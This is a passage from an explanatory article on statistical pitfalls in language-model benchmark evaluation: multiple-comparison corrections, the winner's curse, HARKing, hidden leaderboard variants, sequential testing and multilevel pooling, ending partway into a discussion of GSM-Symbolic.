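Tukey's range test allows for this choice. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the standard error of a single score:

q = 17 / 4.58 = 3.71

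The analyst compares q with the distribution of the range of six scores that differ only by chance. That range is at least 3.71 standard errors about 9% of the time, so p is about 0.09. To be significant at an alpha of 0.05, q would have to be at least 4.03, which corresponds to a gap of 18.5 points.

The same cut-off applies to all 15 pairs of categories, whichever pair the analyst picks after seeing the scores. For the 14-point gap between history and law, the p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.26. A Bonferroni correction for 15 tests would give 0.14 for history and philosophy. Tukey's test is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for pairs that share a category. Without correction, the chance of a false positive grows quickly with the number of groups. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* gives the example of 12 groups with equal true means, where at least one of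 the 66 uncorrected comparisons is significant about 70% of the time.

Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate without a prior omnibus test, and requiring both tests to be significant only reduces power. Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* nonetheless presents pairwise comparisons as a follow-up to a significant omnibus test.

### Why the worst category tends to improve

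A's score of 61 in philosophy depends partly on its true accuracy and partly on which questions happened to be drawn. The lowest of six scores is more likely than the others to understate true accuracy by chance, so A's philosophy score would, on average, be higher on new questions. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If true accuracy is 70% in all six subjects, the lowest of the six scores averages about 64%, but retesting that subject on new questions gives an average of 70%. Ignoring ties, the new score is higher than the old one six times in seven, because all seven scores come from the same distribution and the new one has a one-in-seven chance of being the lowest.

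A developer who sees the 61, trains A on philosophy texts and tests it on 100 new questions could easily credit the training with an improvement that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, the developer can also test the original version of A on the same new questions and compare the two versions.

The effect is smaller if the subjects differ in true accuracy. If true accuracies vary between subjects about as much as scores vary by chance, on average only about half of philosophy's 9-point deficit will disappear. Multilevel models include this kind of adjustment in their estimates.

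Searching more categories makes the lowest score more misleading. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates such a search. It uses a language model to describe the skill each question tests, and groups the questions into a tree of increasingly narrow skills. It then runs binomial tests to find branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of problems that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

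Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct these tests for multiple comparisons. They leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold, which doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. Their comparison of search methods is safer because they find the weaknesses on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) warns of the same problem in studies of treatment effects, where an estimate of a promising subgroup's effect can be biased and too optimistic if it uses the same data that researchers used to pick the subgroup.

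### Hypotheses formed after the results

An analyst who notices the low philosophy score can easily think of an explanation, such as a shortage of philosophy in the training data, and then write the paper as if the plan had always been to test it. This is called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) quotes Kerr's 1998 remark that HARKing "translates Type 1 errors [false positives] into theory". The paper adds that in machine learning it can mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, or choosing the metric after seeing the results. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that HARKing isn't always deliberate, because hindsight bias and confirmation bias can lead honest researchers into it.

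*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) compares HARKing with choosing datasets to fit a hypothesis. In its example, Ann and Bob both expect one technique to win, but a rival does better on the first three datasets. Ann publishes the rival's win as though she had predicted it. Bob keeps trying datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Both mislead their readers, but Bob's paper is worse because it omits the results that contradict its conclusion.

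Unreported choices also enlarge the family of tests. The analyst could have grouped the 600 questions by format instead of subject, used a different prompt or given partial credit. Three prompts, two category schemes and two metrics make 12 possible analyses. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The real figure is lower because the analyses share questions, but it is still above 5%. This problem arises even if the analyst doesn't run all 12, as long as different scores would have led to a different choice.

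*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much the choice of test setup can change models' scores and rankings. Twelve models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setup, including one that ranked eleventh under the standard setup. The most influential choice was whether to read the answer from generated text or to pick the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

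Two of the four winning models took first place in 24 of the 26 setups between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won one setup each, by one question and by three, so their wins are less convincing. An author who wanted to promote one of those two could still report only the setup it won.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compares such choices to p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired p-value. He cites a study by Baumann and colleagues on research that uses language models to label data. With state-of-the-art models, 31% of the hypotheses tested led to a wrong conclusion when the model or prompt varied. Deliberately choosing the setup could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

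Sensible prompts can also agree closely. In Messing's own test on MMLU, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. He excluded a fifth prompt because it didn't ask for a letter and the software cut off many of the longer answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from about 3% to 70%.

### Is the top model the best model?

Calling the highest-scoring model the best is also a choice made after seeing the scores. The winner's score tends to be too high because luck helped it win, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and any two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5. The winner's score will be too high by about 2.5 points on average on 600 questions, and by about 6 points in a category of 100 questions.

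*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) estimated that the reported winner is truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, using resampled prompts and data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. These figures don't measure how much worse the wrong winner was. If the top ten models are within 0.2 points of each other, a user who picks the wrong one still gets a model that is almost as good.

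The paper proposes publishing a confidence set of possible winners, using multiple comparisons with the best. In a paired-bootstrap version, the analyst resamples questions, as in the Romano–Wolf method, to estimate how large the biggest lead is likely to be by chance alone. A model is excluded from the set only if another model leads it by more than this. The truly best model is therefore excluded only if chance gives another model an unusually large lead over it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

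In the paper's tests, 95% confidence sets held 8 to 35 models. Sets this large are expected when many models have similar scores. If two models disagree on 20% of 1,000 questions, the lead of one over the other has a standard error of 1.4 points. With a cut-off of about three standard errors, every model within about four points of the leader stays in the set. Being in the set means only that the data can't rule out that model as the best.

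Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how far the top score is inflated. They draw random resamples of m tasks from a benchmark's N tasks, rank the models on each resample, and compare the winner's score there with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The adjustment is

√(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the resample − its score on all N tasks)

The resamples are smaller than the benchmark because an ordinary bootstrap treats small chance gaps between the top models as real. Smaller resamples are noisier, so those gaps matter less, and the square root scales the result back to the full benchmark.

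On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The adjustment lowers both scores to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-ranked model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top tier, using intervals that cover 80% of each model's ranks across the resamples. With 99% intervals, the tier would grow to 29 models.

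The method was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. In a simulation with known true accuracies, the adjustment reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

Their results for LiveBench, which has 81 models, show that the inflation can be much larger within a category:

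| LiveBench questions | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 318 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.72 | 85.61 | 2 |
| Language | 140 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
| Following instructions | 50 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as it does for the standard error. The inflation also depends on how close the leading models are, which is why the adjustment is larger for language than for coding.

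Xu and colleagues also note that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of these increases were smaller than the current leaders' inflation of 0.9 points. This is a reason for caution, but those seven improvements may still be real. The previous record was probably inflated too, so subtracting it from the new score cancels part of the bias.

Which model ranks best also depends on the mix of subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially from one subject to another.

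### Variants that nobody sees

A developer can also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before releasing the model. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company behind the site, replied to critics that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. That policy keeps unreleased variants off the leaderboard, but it also prevents readers from seeing how many were tested.

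If K variants are equally good, the best score is inflated on average by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 independent draws, the inflation is about 2.0 standard deviations. Messing used a sample of 4,676 Arena matches to estimate the inflation on the site's Elo scale at 45 points with human votes, 56 with one language model as judge and one prompt, and 32 when averaging over three judges and five prompts. More votes would reduce the sampling noise but not the noise from relying on one judge. At 3,464 votes per model, he projects inflation of 10 points with human votes, 41 with the single judge and prompt, and 7 with the average over judges and prompts.

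Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. If the variants' leads over a competitor are independent, and the published lead has a one-sided p-value of p, it remains significant as long as

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.05

where k is the number of variants. Model B's 10-point lead over A in law is 2.29 standard errors from zero, which gives a one-sided p of 0.011. It would remain significant if B were the best of four such variants, but not of five.

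In practice, variants of one model make similar mistakes, so each extra variant tried raises the best score by chance less than an independent one would. In the paper's examples, 27 correlated variants require the same cut-off as 5 to 19 independent ones. The correlation is hard to estimate, even when the variants are public. In one family of Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.90 across all individual questions but 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, where the variants agreed less, contributed 91% of the variance. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions, the correlation of the overall score rose to 0.92. They therefore report the permitted number of variants as a curve, with one value for each assumed minimum correlation.

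They then applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even before any allowance for hidden variants. This is mostly because the models' scores were so close, with a median lead of only 0.17 standard errors. Of the three remaining leads, the third-ranked model's was no longer supported if there had been three or more variants. The top-ranked model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, held up only if the variants were similar enough. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the second version of the leaderboard passed every check. The method assumes that the developer had a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its benchmark scores.

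### Checking the scores as they arrive

Analysts can also choose when to stop adding questions. Suppose the first 100 law questions show no significant difference between two equally good models, so the analyst adds another 100 and tests all 200 together. Each test has an alpha of 0.05, but the chance of at least one false positive across the two tests is about 8%. With five equally spaced tests, it is about 14%.

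Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times during each run. Standard rank intervals with Holm's correction were wrong at some point in 30% of runs using McNemar's exact test and in 51% using a paired z-test. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. Their own method was wrong in 1.6% of runs, even with 200 checks.

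The method treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether B is better than A, the gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current capital on each question. For questions drawn at random from a large population, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ × (B's score − A's score)

If B is no better than A, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole sequence of bets, so the analyst can check the capital after every question. The method averages over five values of λ, from 0.03 to 0.5, because the best value depends on the size of B's lead, which is unknown.

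In law, only B is right on 15 questions and only A on 5. With λ = 0.5, the capital after all 100 questions is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7, and the average over the five values is 5.3. This average is well short of the required 20, although the ordinary one-sided exact test gives p = 0.021. A guarantee that holds each time the results are checked therefore requires stronger evidence from a small category.

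For several models, the method starts with every possible ranking, including ties (13 for three models). Each ranking implies that certain models are no better than certain others, so the gamblers who bet against those claims should not build up much capital. When their average capital reaches 20, the method permanently removes that ranking. At each look, a model's rank confidence sequence gives the set of ranks it holds in the remaining rankings. With at least 95% probability, the true ranking is never removed at any look, and as long as it remains, every reported set contains the model's true rank.

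Stopping an evaluation early can save a lot of computation. Khosravi and Huo identified the top three of 395 models on MMLU using 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from third place. But halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, their method had confirmed almost none of the differences among the top 20. The method also requires a question order that doesn't depend on the scores and a fixed list of models, so it can't handle a leaderboard that keeps adding models.

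### Remedies and their costs

Suppose that A's true accuracies are 78% in history and 61% in philosophy. The chance of detecting this 17-point gap depends on how the analyst deals with selection:

| Approach | Questions per category in the test | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pair chosen in advance, two-sided test | 100 | 75% |
| Any pair, Tukey's test | 100 | 41% |
| Pair chosen on one half, one-sided test on the other | 50 | 58% |
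| Pair chosen on the original questions, one-sided test on new ones | 100 new | 84% |

The last two figures apply only if the analyst uses the first set of questions to pick the right pair and to set the direction of the one-sided test.

Fixing the hypothesis in advance requires no extra questions, but the analyst needs a reason to suspect philosophy before seeing any scores. Preregistration, or publishing a dated plan, lets readers check that the hypothesis came first. It only works if the plan also specifies the prompt, categories, metric and test. On a public benchmark, the analyst may already have seen how similar models scored. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't available yet. However, the analyst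 has to wait for the release, and the result concerns a different model.

*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that researchers can be just as transparent by stating that they formed a hypothesis after seeing the results. This works well for the philosophy score if the paper reports all six categories, because readers can then apply Tukey's test themselves. They can't correct for prompts or category schemes that the paper doesn't mention. Registration doesn't have to prevent unexpected discoveries. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* recommends letting researchers relabel a confirmatory study as exploratory, which would give Ann an honest way to publish the rival's win.

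If the questions are split in half, the analyst can search the first half freely for a comparison and test it on the second, but the smaller test has less power. Whole clusters, such as all the questions on one legal text, have to stay in the same half. The analyst can also use only one split, since trying several and reporting the best would again mean choosing a result after seeing the scores. New questions avoid the loss of power, but someone has to write them, and they must come from the same source and be as hard as the originals.

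Simultaneous intervals require no new data and remain valid for any choice among the comparisons they cover. Tukey's 95% interval for the gap between history and philosophy runs from about −1 to 35 points, compared with 4 to 30 without correction. For A's accuracy in its best category, a Bonferroni correction over six categories widens the interval from 70–86% to 67–89%. These intervals are wider than necessary when one candidate is far ahead, because luck then has little effect on which candidate comes first. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose an interval that shrinks towards the uncorrected one as the winner's lead grows.

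Conditional inference measures how surprising the winning result is, given that it won. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a rule for independent tests that rejects the null hypothesis with the smallest p-value only if that p-value is below alpha times the second smallest. This works because, if that null hypothesis is true, the smallest p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the second smallest.

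In the earlier example of six tests of B against A, the two smallest p-values were 0.004 for philosophy and 0.009 for biology. Their ratio is 0.44, far above 0.05, so the rule doesn't reject the null hypothesis for philosophy, although Bonferroni does. With six tests, the rule is more lenient than Bonferroni only when the second-smallest p-value is above 1/6. Strong evidence of a difference in biology therefore makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis for philosophy, so the rule is a poor choice when several categories may show real differences.

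Conditional intervals can be extremely wide when the winner has several close competitors, and Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that their expected length is infinite. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) combined conditional and simultaneous intervals into a hybrid that avoids this problem. However, the hybrid's guarantee holds on average over the candidates that might have won, not separately for each one.

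## Can a multilevel model replace corrected significance tests?

A multilevel model adjusts the scores themselves, whereas the Bonferroni, Holm and Tukey corrections leave them unchanged and require stronger evidence before a gap counts as significant. The model treats the true accuracies in the six categories as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and moves each score towards the average, with noisier scores moving further. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that this adjustment, called partial pooling, usually makes the corrections unnecessary.

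Corrections limit how often an analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the true difference is exactly zero, but Gelman and colleagues doubt that such differences exist in education or social science. They worry more about Type S errors, which get the sign wrong, and Type M errors, which get the magnitude badly wrong. Concluding that A is better at law than at history when the reverse is true would be a Type S error. Both errors are more likely when the estimates are noisy. A Bonferroni correction widens the interval but doesn't change the estimate at its centre, so A's philosophy score stays at 61 even if an unrepresentative set of questions distorted it.

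### Half of the spread is noise

Model A's six scores have a variance of 42. If A had a true accuracy of 70% in every subject, chance alone would give a variance of about 70 × 30 / 100 = 21. That leaves about 21 for real differences between subjects. Write τ² for this real variance and σ² for the sampling variance of one score. The partially pooled estimate is

mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − mean)

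Here the fraction is 21/42, so every score moves halfway to the mean of 70.

| Category | Score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| History | 78 | 74 |
| Economics | 75 | 72.5 |
| Physics | 72 | 71 |
| Biology | 70 | 70 |
| Law | 64 | 67 |
| Philosophy | 61 | 65.5 |

The gap between history and philosophy shrinks from 17 points to 8.5. Its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 17.5 points, about half as wide as Tukey's interval of −1 to 35. The extra precision comes from the assumption that the six subjects have something in common. (This simple version, called empirical Bayes, treats the estimated mean and variance as exact.)

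Pooling shrinks the gap faster than it shrinks the uncertainty, so fewer gaps are significant. The usual z-score is multiplied by

1 / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

which is 0.71 for model A. The raw gap needed for significance therefore depends on how much the subjects really differ:

| True standard deviation between categories (points) | Share of each deviation kept | Raw gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 20% | 28 |
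| 4.6 | 50% | 18 |
| 9.2 | 80% | 14 |

An uncorrected test requires a gap of 12.7 points, and Tukey's test requires 18.5. For model A, partial pooling is therefore about as strict as Tukey's test. It is much stricter than Tukey's test when accuracy is nearly the same across subjects, and close to an uncorrected test when accuracy differs a lot.

If the assumed common distribution is right, the pooled estimates also stay valid when the analyst picks the lowest category after seeing the scores. A retest of philosophy on new questions should give 65.5 on average, so the pooled estimate already allows for regression to the mean.

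Gelman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating eight schools that coached pupils for a college entrance exam. Each school's estimated effect had a standard error of 9 to 18 points. They compared all 28 pairs of schools, in 1,000 simulations for each size of true difference:

| True standard deviation between schools | Method | Pairs significant | Correct sign among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
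| 5 | Partial pooling | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 | Partial pooling | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller differences, separate estimates gave at least one significant pair in 47% of simulations, and partial pooling in 5%. But with the larger differences, partial pooling found the right direction for only about 3% of pairs, compared with about 10% for separate estimates. The separate estimates had no correction for multiple comparisons, so the simulation shows that pooling is more reliable than making no correction, but not that it beats Holm or Tukey.

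They compared a multilevel model with a correction that controls the false discovery rate, using the average mathematics scores of US states. The states differ a lot, and the multilevel model found clear differences between more pairs of states. Part of the gap may come from the model's looser threshold. They counted one state as better than another if it was ahead in 95% of the model's simulated draws, which takes a lead of only 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

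### One equation for several models and categories

With several language models, a single equation can describe every answer:

log-odds(correct) = overall level + a (model) + c (category) + g (model and category) + q (question)

The terms c, g and q are random effects, and q is the same as the item effect in a mixed logistic model. The model-by-category effect g is a model's particular strength or weakness in one category, beyond what its general level and the category's difficulty would predict. Each of the five hypotheses about categories corresponds to a different combination of terms:

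| Question | Quantity to examine |
|---|---|
| Is A equally accurate in law and history? | (c_law + g_A,law) − (c_history + g_A,history) |
| Is A equally accurate in all categories? | spread of c + g_A across the categories |
| Are A and B equally accurate in law? | (a_A + g_A,law) − (a_B + g_B,law) |
| Is B's lead the same in law and history? | (g_B,law − g_A,law) − (g_B,history − g_A,history) |
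| Are models in general equally accurate in law and history? | c_law − c_history |

If the analyst leaves out g, they assume that B's lead over A is the same in every category, and no data can show otherwise. The standard deviation of g measures how specialised the language models are. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the average scores of seven language models. After they allowed for features of the languages and of the models' tokenizers, the model-by-language effects had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on understanding tasks and 5.3 on reasoning tasks. A difference of differences contains four such effects, so its typical size would be about 9 to 11 points.

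An analyst can also test all the g terms together. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) compared an equation with model-by-domain terms to one without them. The test statistic was 1,609, whereas chance alone would give about 14, so the models' relative strengths clearly differed between domains.

Not every multilevel model pools the categories. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models transfer grammatical patterns between languages, uses a model with random effects for test items and training runs. But each of its 24 experimental conditions has its own average with a wide, fixed prior, so the estimates for the conditions hardly influence one another. Random item effects improve such a model's standard errors, but they don't correct for the number of comparisons between conditions.

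### What changed on real benchmarks

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian multilevel models to evaluation results. It recommends the framework especially when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is common for AI agents because one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

Luettgau and colleagues' first example, however, has plenty of data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model estimates its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The usual formula gives almost identical intervals. They describe the conventional error bars as too narrow, but they compare a 95% interval with a single standard error, which would be narrower under either method.

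The multilevel model did change the overall score. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of them are to reasoning questions. The model weights the two domains equally, so its overall estimate falls midway between them. Averaging the two domain scores would give much the same result.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning. The multilevel model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within language models, which pulls each benchmark's estimate towards its domain's average. GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in both the ordinary t-tests and the multilevel model. Neither analysis paired the two language models' answers to the same questions. A plain test of the difference between the DS-1000 and BoolQ gaps gives a z of about 3.3, even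 without pairing. It therefore supports the claim that the gap was larger on DS-1000, which Luettgau and colleagues say only the multilevel intervals support.

In the third example, four language models attempted 165 agent tasks from the GAIA benchmark, about ten times each. A model usually passed all of its attempts at a task or failed all of them. An equation that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that didn't. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. This example is a better case for the framework, because averaging over tasks would have hidden how the effect of effort varied with difficulty.

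Only the pooling of category estimates in a multilevel model could replace a correction for multiple comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues say that no correction is necessary because one equation estimates everything at once, but that reason isn't sufficient. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also estimates its task categories in one equation, with a random effect for each language model, but it gives every category a separate, unpooled coefficient and so rightly applies a Bonferroni correction to the pairwise comparisons.

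Their rule for comparing two models can also call them equivalent when one could be much worse. It treats two accuracies as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose another model scores 68% on 10,000 law questions, with an interval of 67 to 69. That lies inside A's interval of 55 to 73, yet A could be more than 10 points worse. It is safer to calculate the probability that the difference is within a chosen margin. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) does this for pairs of classifiers tested on many datasets. For model A, the pooled gap between history and law is 7 points, and the probability that the true gap is under 5 points in either direction is about 33%.

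The clearest evidence that pooling improves category scores predates HiBayES. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 small samples from each of a dozen multiple-choice datasets, used them to estimate the accuracy of four small language models by topic, and checked the estimates against accuracy on the full datasets. Their formula is the one in the worked example, except that it moves each score towards a regression prediction instead of a plain mean. The mean squared error was 30% lower on average than that of simple topic averages, an improvement that would otherwise take about 40% more questions. The intervals were 20% narrower. Some contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, though mostly at least 90%. Pooling made the estimates worse on the BIG-bench tasks that required written answers, where the typical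 error rose from about 3.2 points to 4.0.

Overall rankings change less. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 4,272 language models on 56 MMLU subjects. They used a penalty to pull each subject's ranking of the models towards a common one, and gave more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Their overall ranking correlated at 0.958 with the ranking by average score, and the two shared 19 of their top 20 models. The method gave no weight to about a fifth of the questions. Average accuracy on these was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests some have wrong answer keys.

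A different kind of pooling had a larger effect in Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They grouped similar prompts automatically, assumed one success rate per group, and gave every group equal weight. On one set of adversarial prompts, two models' success rates changed from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%. Their method mostly removes the influence of near-duplicate prompts. Each group has a separate prior, so the groups' estimated rates don't move towards one another.

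### How pooled estimates can mislead

Six categories are too few to estimate precisely how much categories differ in general. For model A, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation between subjects runs from 0 to about 15 points. If it were 0, the estimate for philosophy would move all the way to 70, and if it were 15, only to about 62. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the possible standard deviations instead of picking one. With a flat prior on the standard deviation, it gives 65 for philosophy, close to the simple estimate of 65.5. More categories make the standard deviation much easier to estimate. With up to 63 languages, Uppadhyay and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between languages on understanding tasks as 7.8 points, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 9.2. More language models help to estimate the model-by-category effects, but with only seven, the prior still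 strongly influenced the effects specific to each model.

When the data are weak, the prior can determine the result. In its first example, HiBayES uses a prior under which the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 4 points for a model that scores around 70%. Claude's coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds, far more than this prior makes likely, but thousands of answers outweighed it. Model A has only 100 questions per category, so the same prior would shrink its 17-point gap between history and philosophy to about 3 points, compared with 9 under the flat prior.

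Luettgau and colleagues answer the general complaint about priors by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them, and that simulating data from a prior shows whether it is reasonable. This is a good defence of using a prior, but it does not justify copying a default one. The analyst should also report how the answer changes under other sensible priors. Llewellyn and colleagues did this, and their results changed only under particularly strong priors.

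Partial pooling also assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests which will score higher. This fails if, say, the law and philosophy questions are open-ended and the rest are multiple-choice. The model can account for this by including question format as a predictor, so that law moves towards the expected score for open-ended subjects instead of the overall mean. Uppadhyay and colleagues included predictors such as script, language family and the amount of available text, and the unexplained standard deviation between languages fell from 7.8 points to 3.5 on understanding tasks. Gelman and colleagues add that the classical corrections usually treat all comparisons alike too.

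Pooling does the most harm to estimates for categories whose true accuracy is far from the mean. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), whether pooling makes a single estimate worse on average depends on how precise the estimate already was and how far the true value is from the mean. Pooling moves model A's scores halfway to the mean, which on average improves the estimate for any category whose true accuracy is within about 8 points of the mean and worsens it for those further away.

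Suppose A had scored 40 in philosophy instead of 61. With six categories, that one score would greatly increase the estimated spread, and pooling would raise the 40 only to 43. But among 57 subjects that otherwise varied as A's do now, one outlier would barely affect the spread, and pooling would raise the 40 to about 51. A distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve reduces this problem. College mathematics is a real example of an unusual subject. In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, its ranking of the models correlated only 0.44 with the overall ranking. When they forced all subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

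Finally, partial pooling doesn't control the family-wise error rate. If A had the same true accuracy in all six subjects, the simple version would still find at least one significant gap between 6 and 7% of the time, compared with 37% for uncorrected tests. If three subjects instead had a true accuracy of 80% and the other three 40%, the spread would be so large that pooling would hardly move the scores, and comparisons within each group of three would be almost uncorrected. At least one of those comparisons would be falsely significant about a fifth of the time.

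### When a corrected test is the better choice

A corrected test is better when someone has to act on a rule fixed in advance. Suppose a firm and its supplier agree that the firm may cancel the contract if a new version of a model is significantly worse than the old one in any of six categories. With Holm's method and valid tests, the supplier would lose the contract by bad luck at most 5% of the time, whatever the true accuracies are. With a multilevel model, that rate depends on the prior and on how the categories really vary, so both sides would have reason to dispute it.

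Corrected tests also suit cases where differences of exactly zero are realistic, such as a check that a software update has left a model unchanged. Gelman and colleagues accept correction in genetics, where most of thousands of effects may be zero. They also accept it for a study which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters (52% against 44%, p = 0.015). Real differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. The data allowed about 20 similar comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.0025, and the finding would not have been significant.

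With only two or three categories, there is too little information to estimate how much accuracy varies between them, so a significance test is simpler than a multilevel model and depends less on the prior.

Multilevel estimates are more useful for judging how large the differences are. A developer deciding which of 57 subjects most needs new training data needs the best estimate for each, which a list of significant results doesn't provide. Many papers could use both methods. For A's gap between history and philosophy, Tukey's test gives a p-value of 0.09 and the pooled interval just includes zero, so the evidence is inconclusive by either method. But the pooled estimate of 8.5 points is a better forecast of the gap on new questions than the observed 17.

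A multilevel analysis also gives the analyst more choices, including the priors, the predictors and which effects to pool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Welcome to HiBayES* recommends using the software after the researcher has explored the data and proposed candidate models. That works well for repeated evaluations, where the analyst can use one round of results to choose the equation for the next. But pooling doesn't correct for choosing an equation after seeing the scores it will be used to analyze.

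## How did these choices change the conclusions drawn from GSM-Symbolic?

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) compares two question categories: school mathematics problems from an older benchmark, GSM8K, and rewritten versions of the same problems. The researchers picked 100 GSM8K problems at random and turned each into a template in which the names and numbers can change. They generated 50 variants of each problem, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on the originals and the variants. Most models did worse on the variants. The paper suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data. It also proposes that the models copy reasoning steps from that data and are incapable of formal reasoning.

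### Three tests of the same drop

GSM-Symbolic has no significance test in its main text. It reports that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was "more than one standard deviation" away from the average score on the variants. According to the paper's results table, 20 of these differences are drops and one is a 13.6-point rise for Llama3-8b. One standard deviation is a lenient criterion because, if the originals were one more set from the same templates, a model's score on them would be that far from the average about 32% of the time.

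An appendix adds a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the originals as an exact number and asks whether the 50 variant scores differ from it. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88% of the originals and 82.1% of the variants, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The statistic is

t = 5.9 / (3.38 / √50) = 12.3

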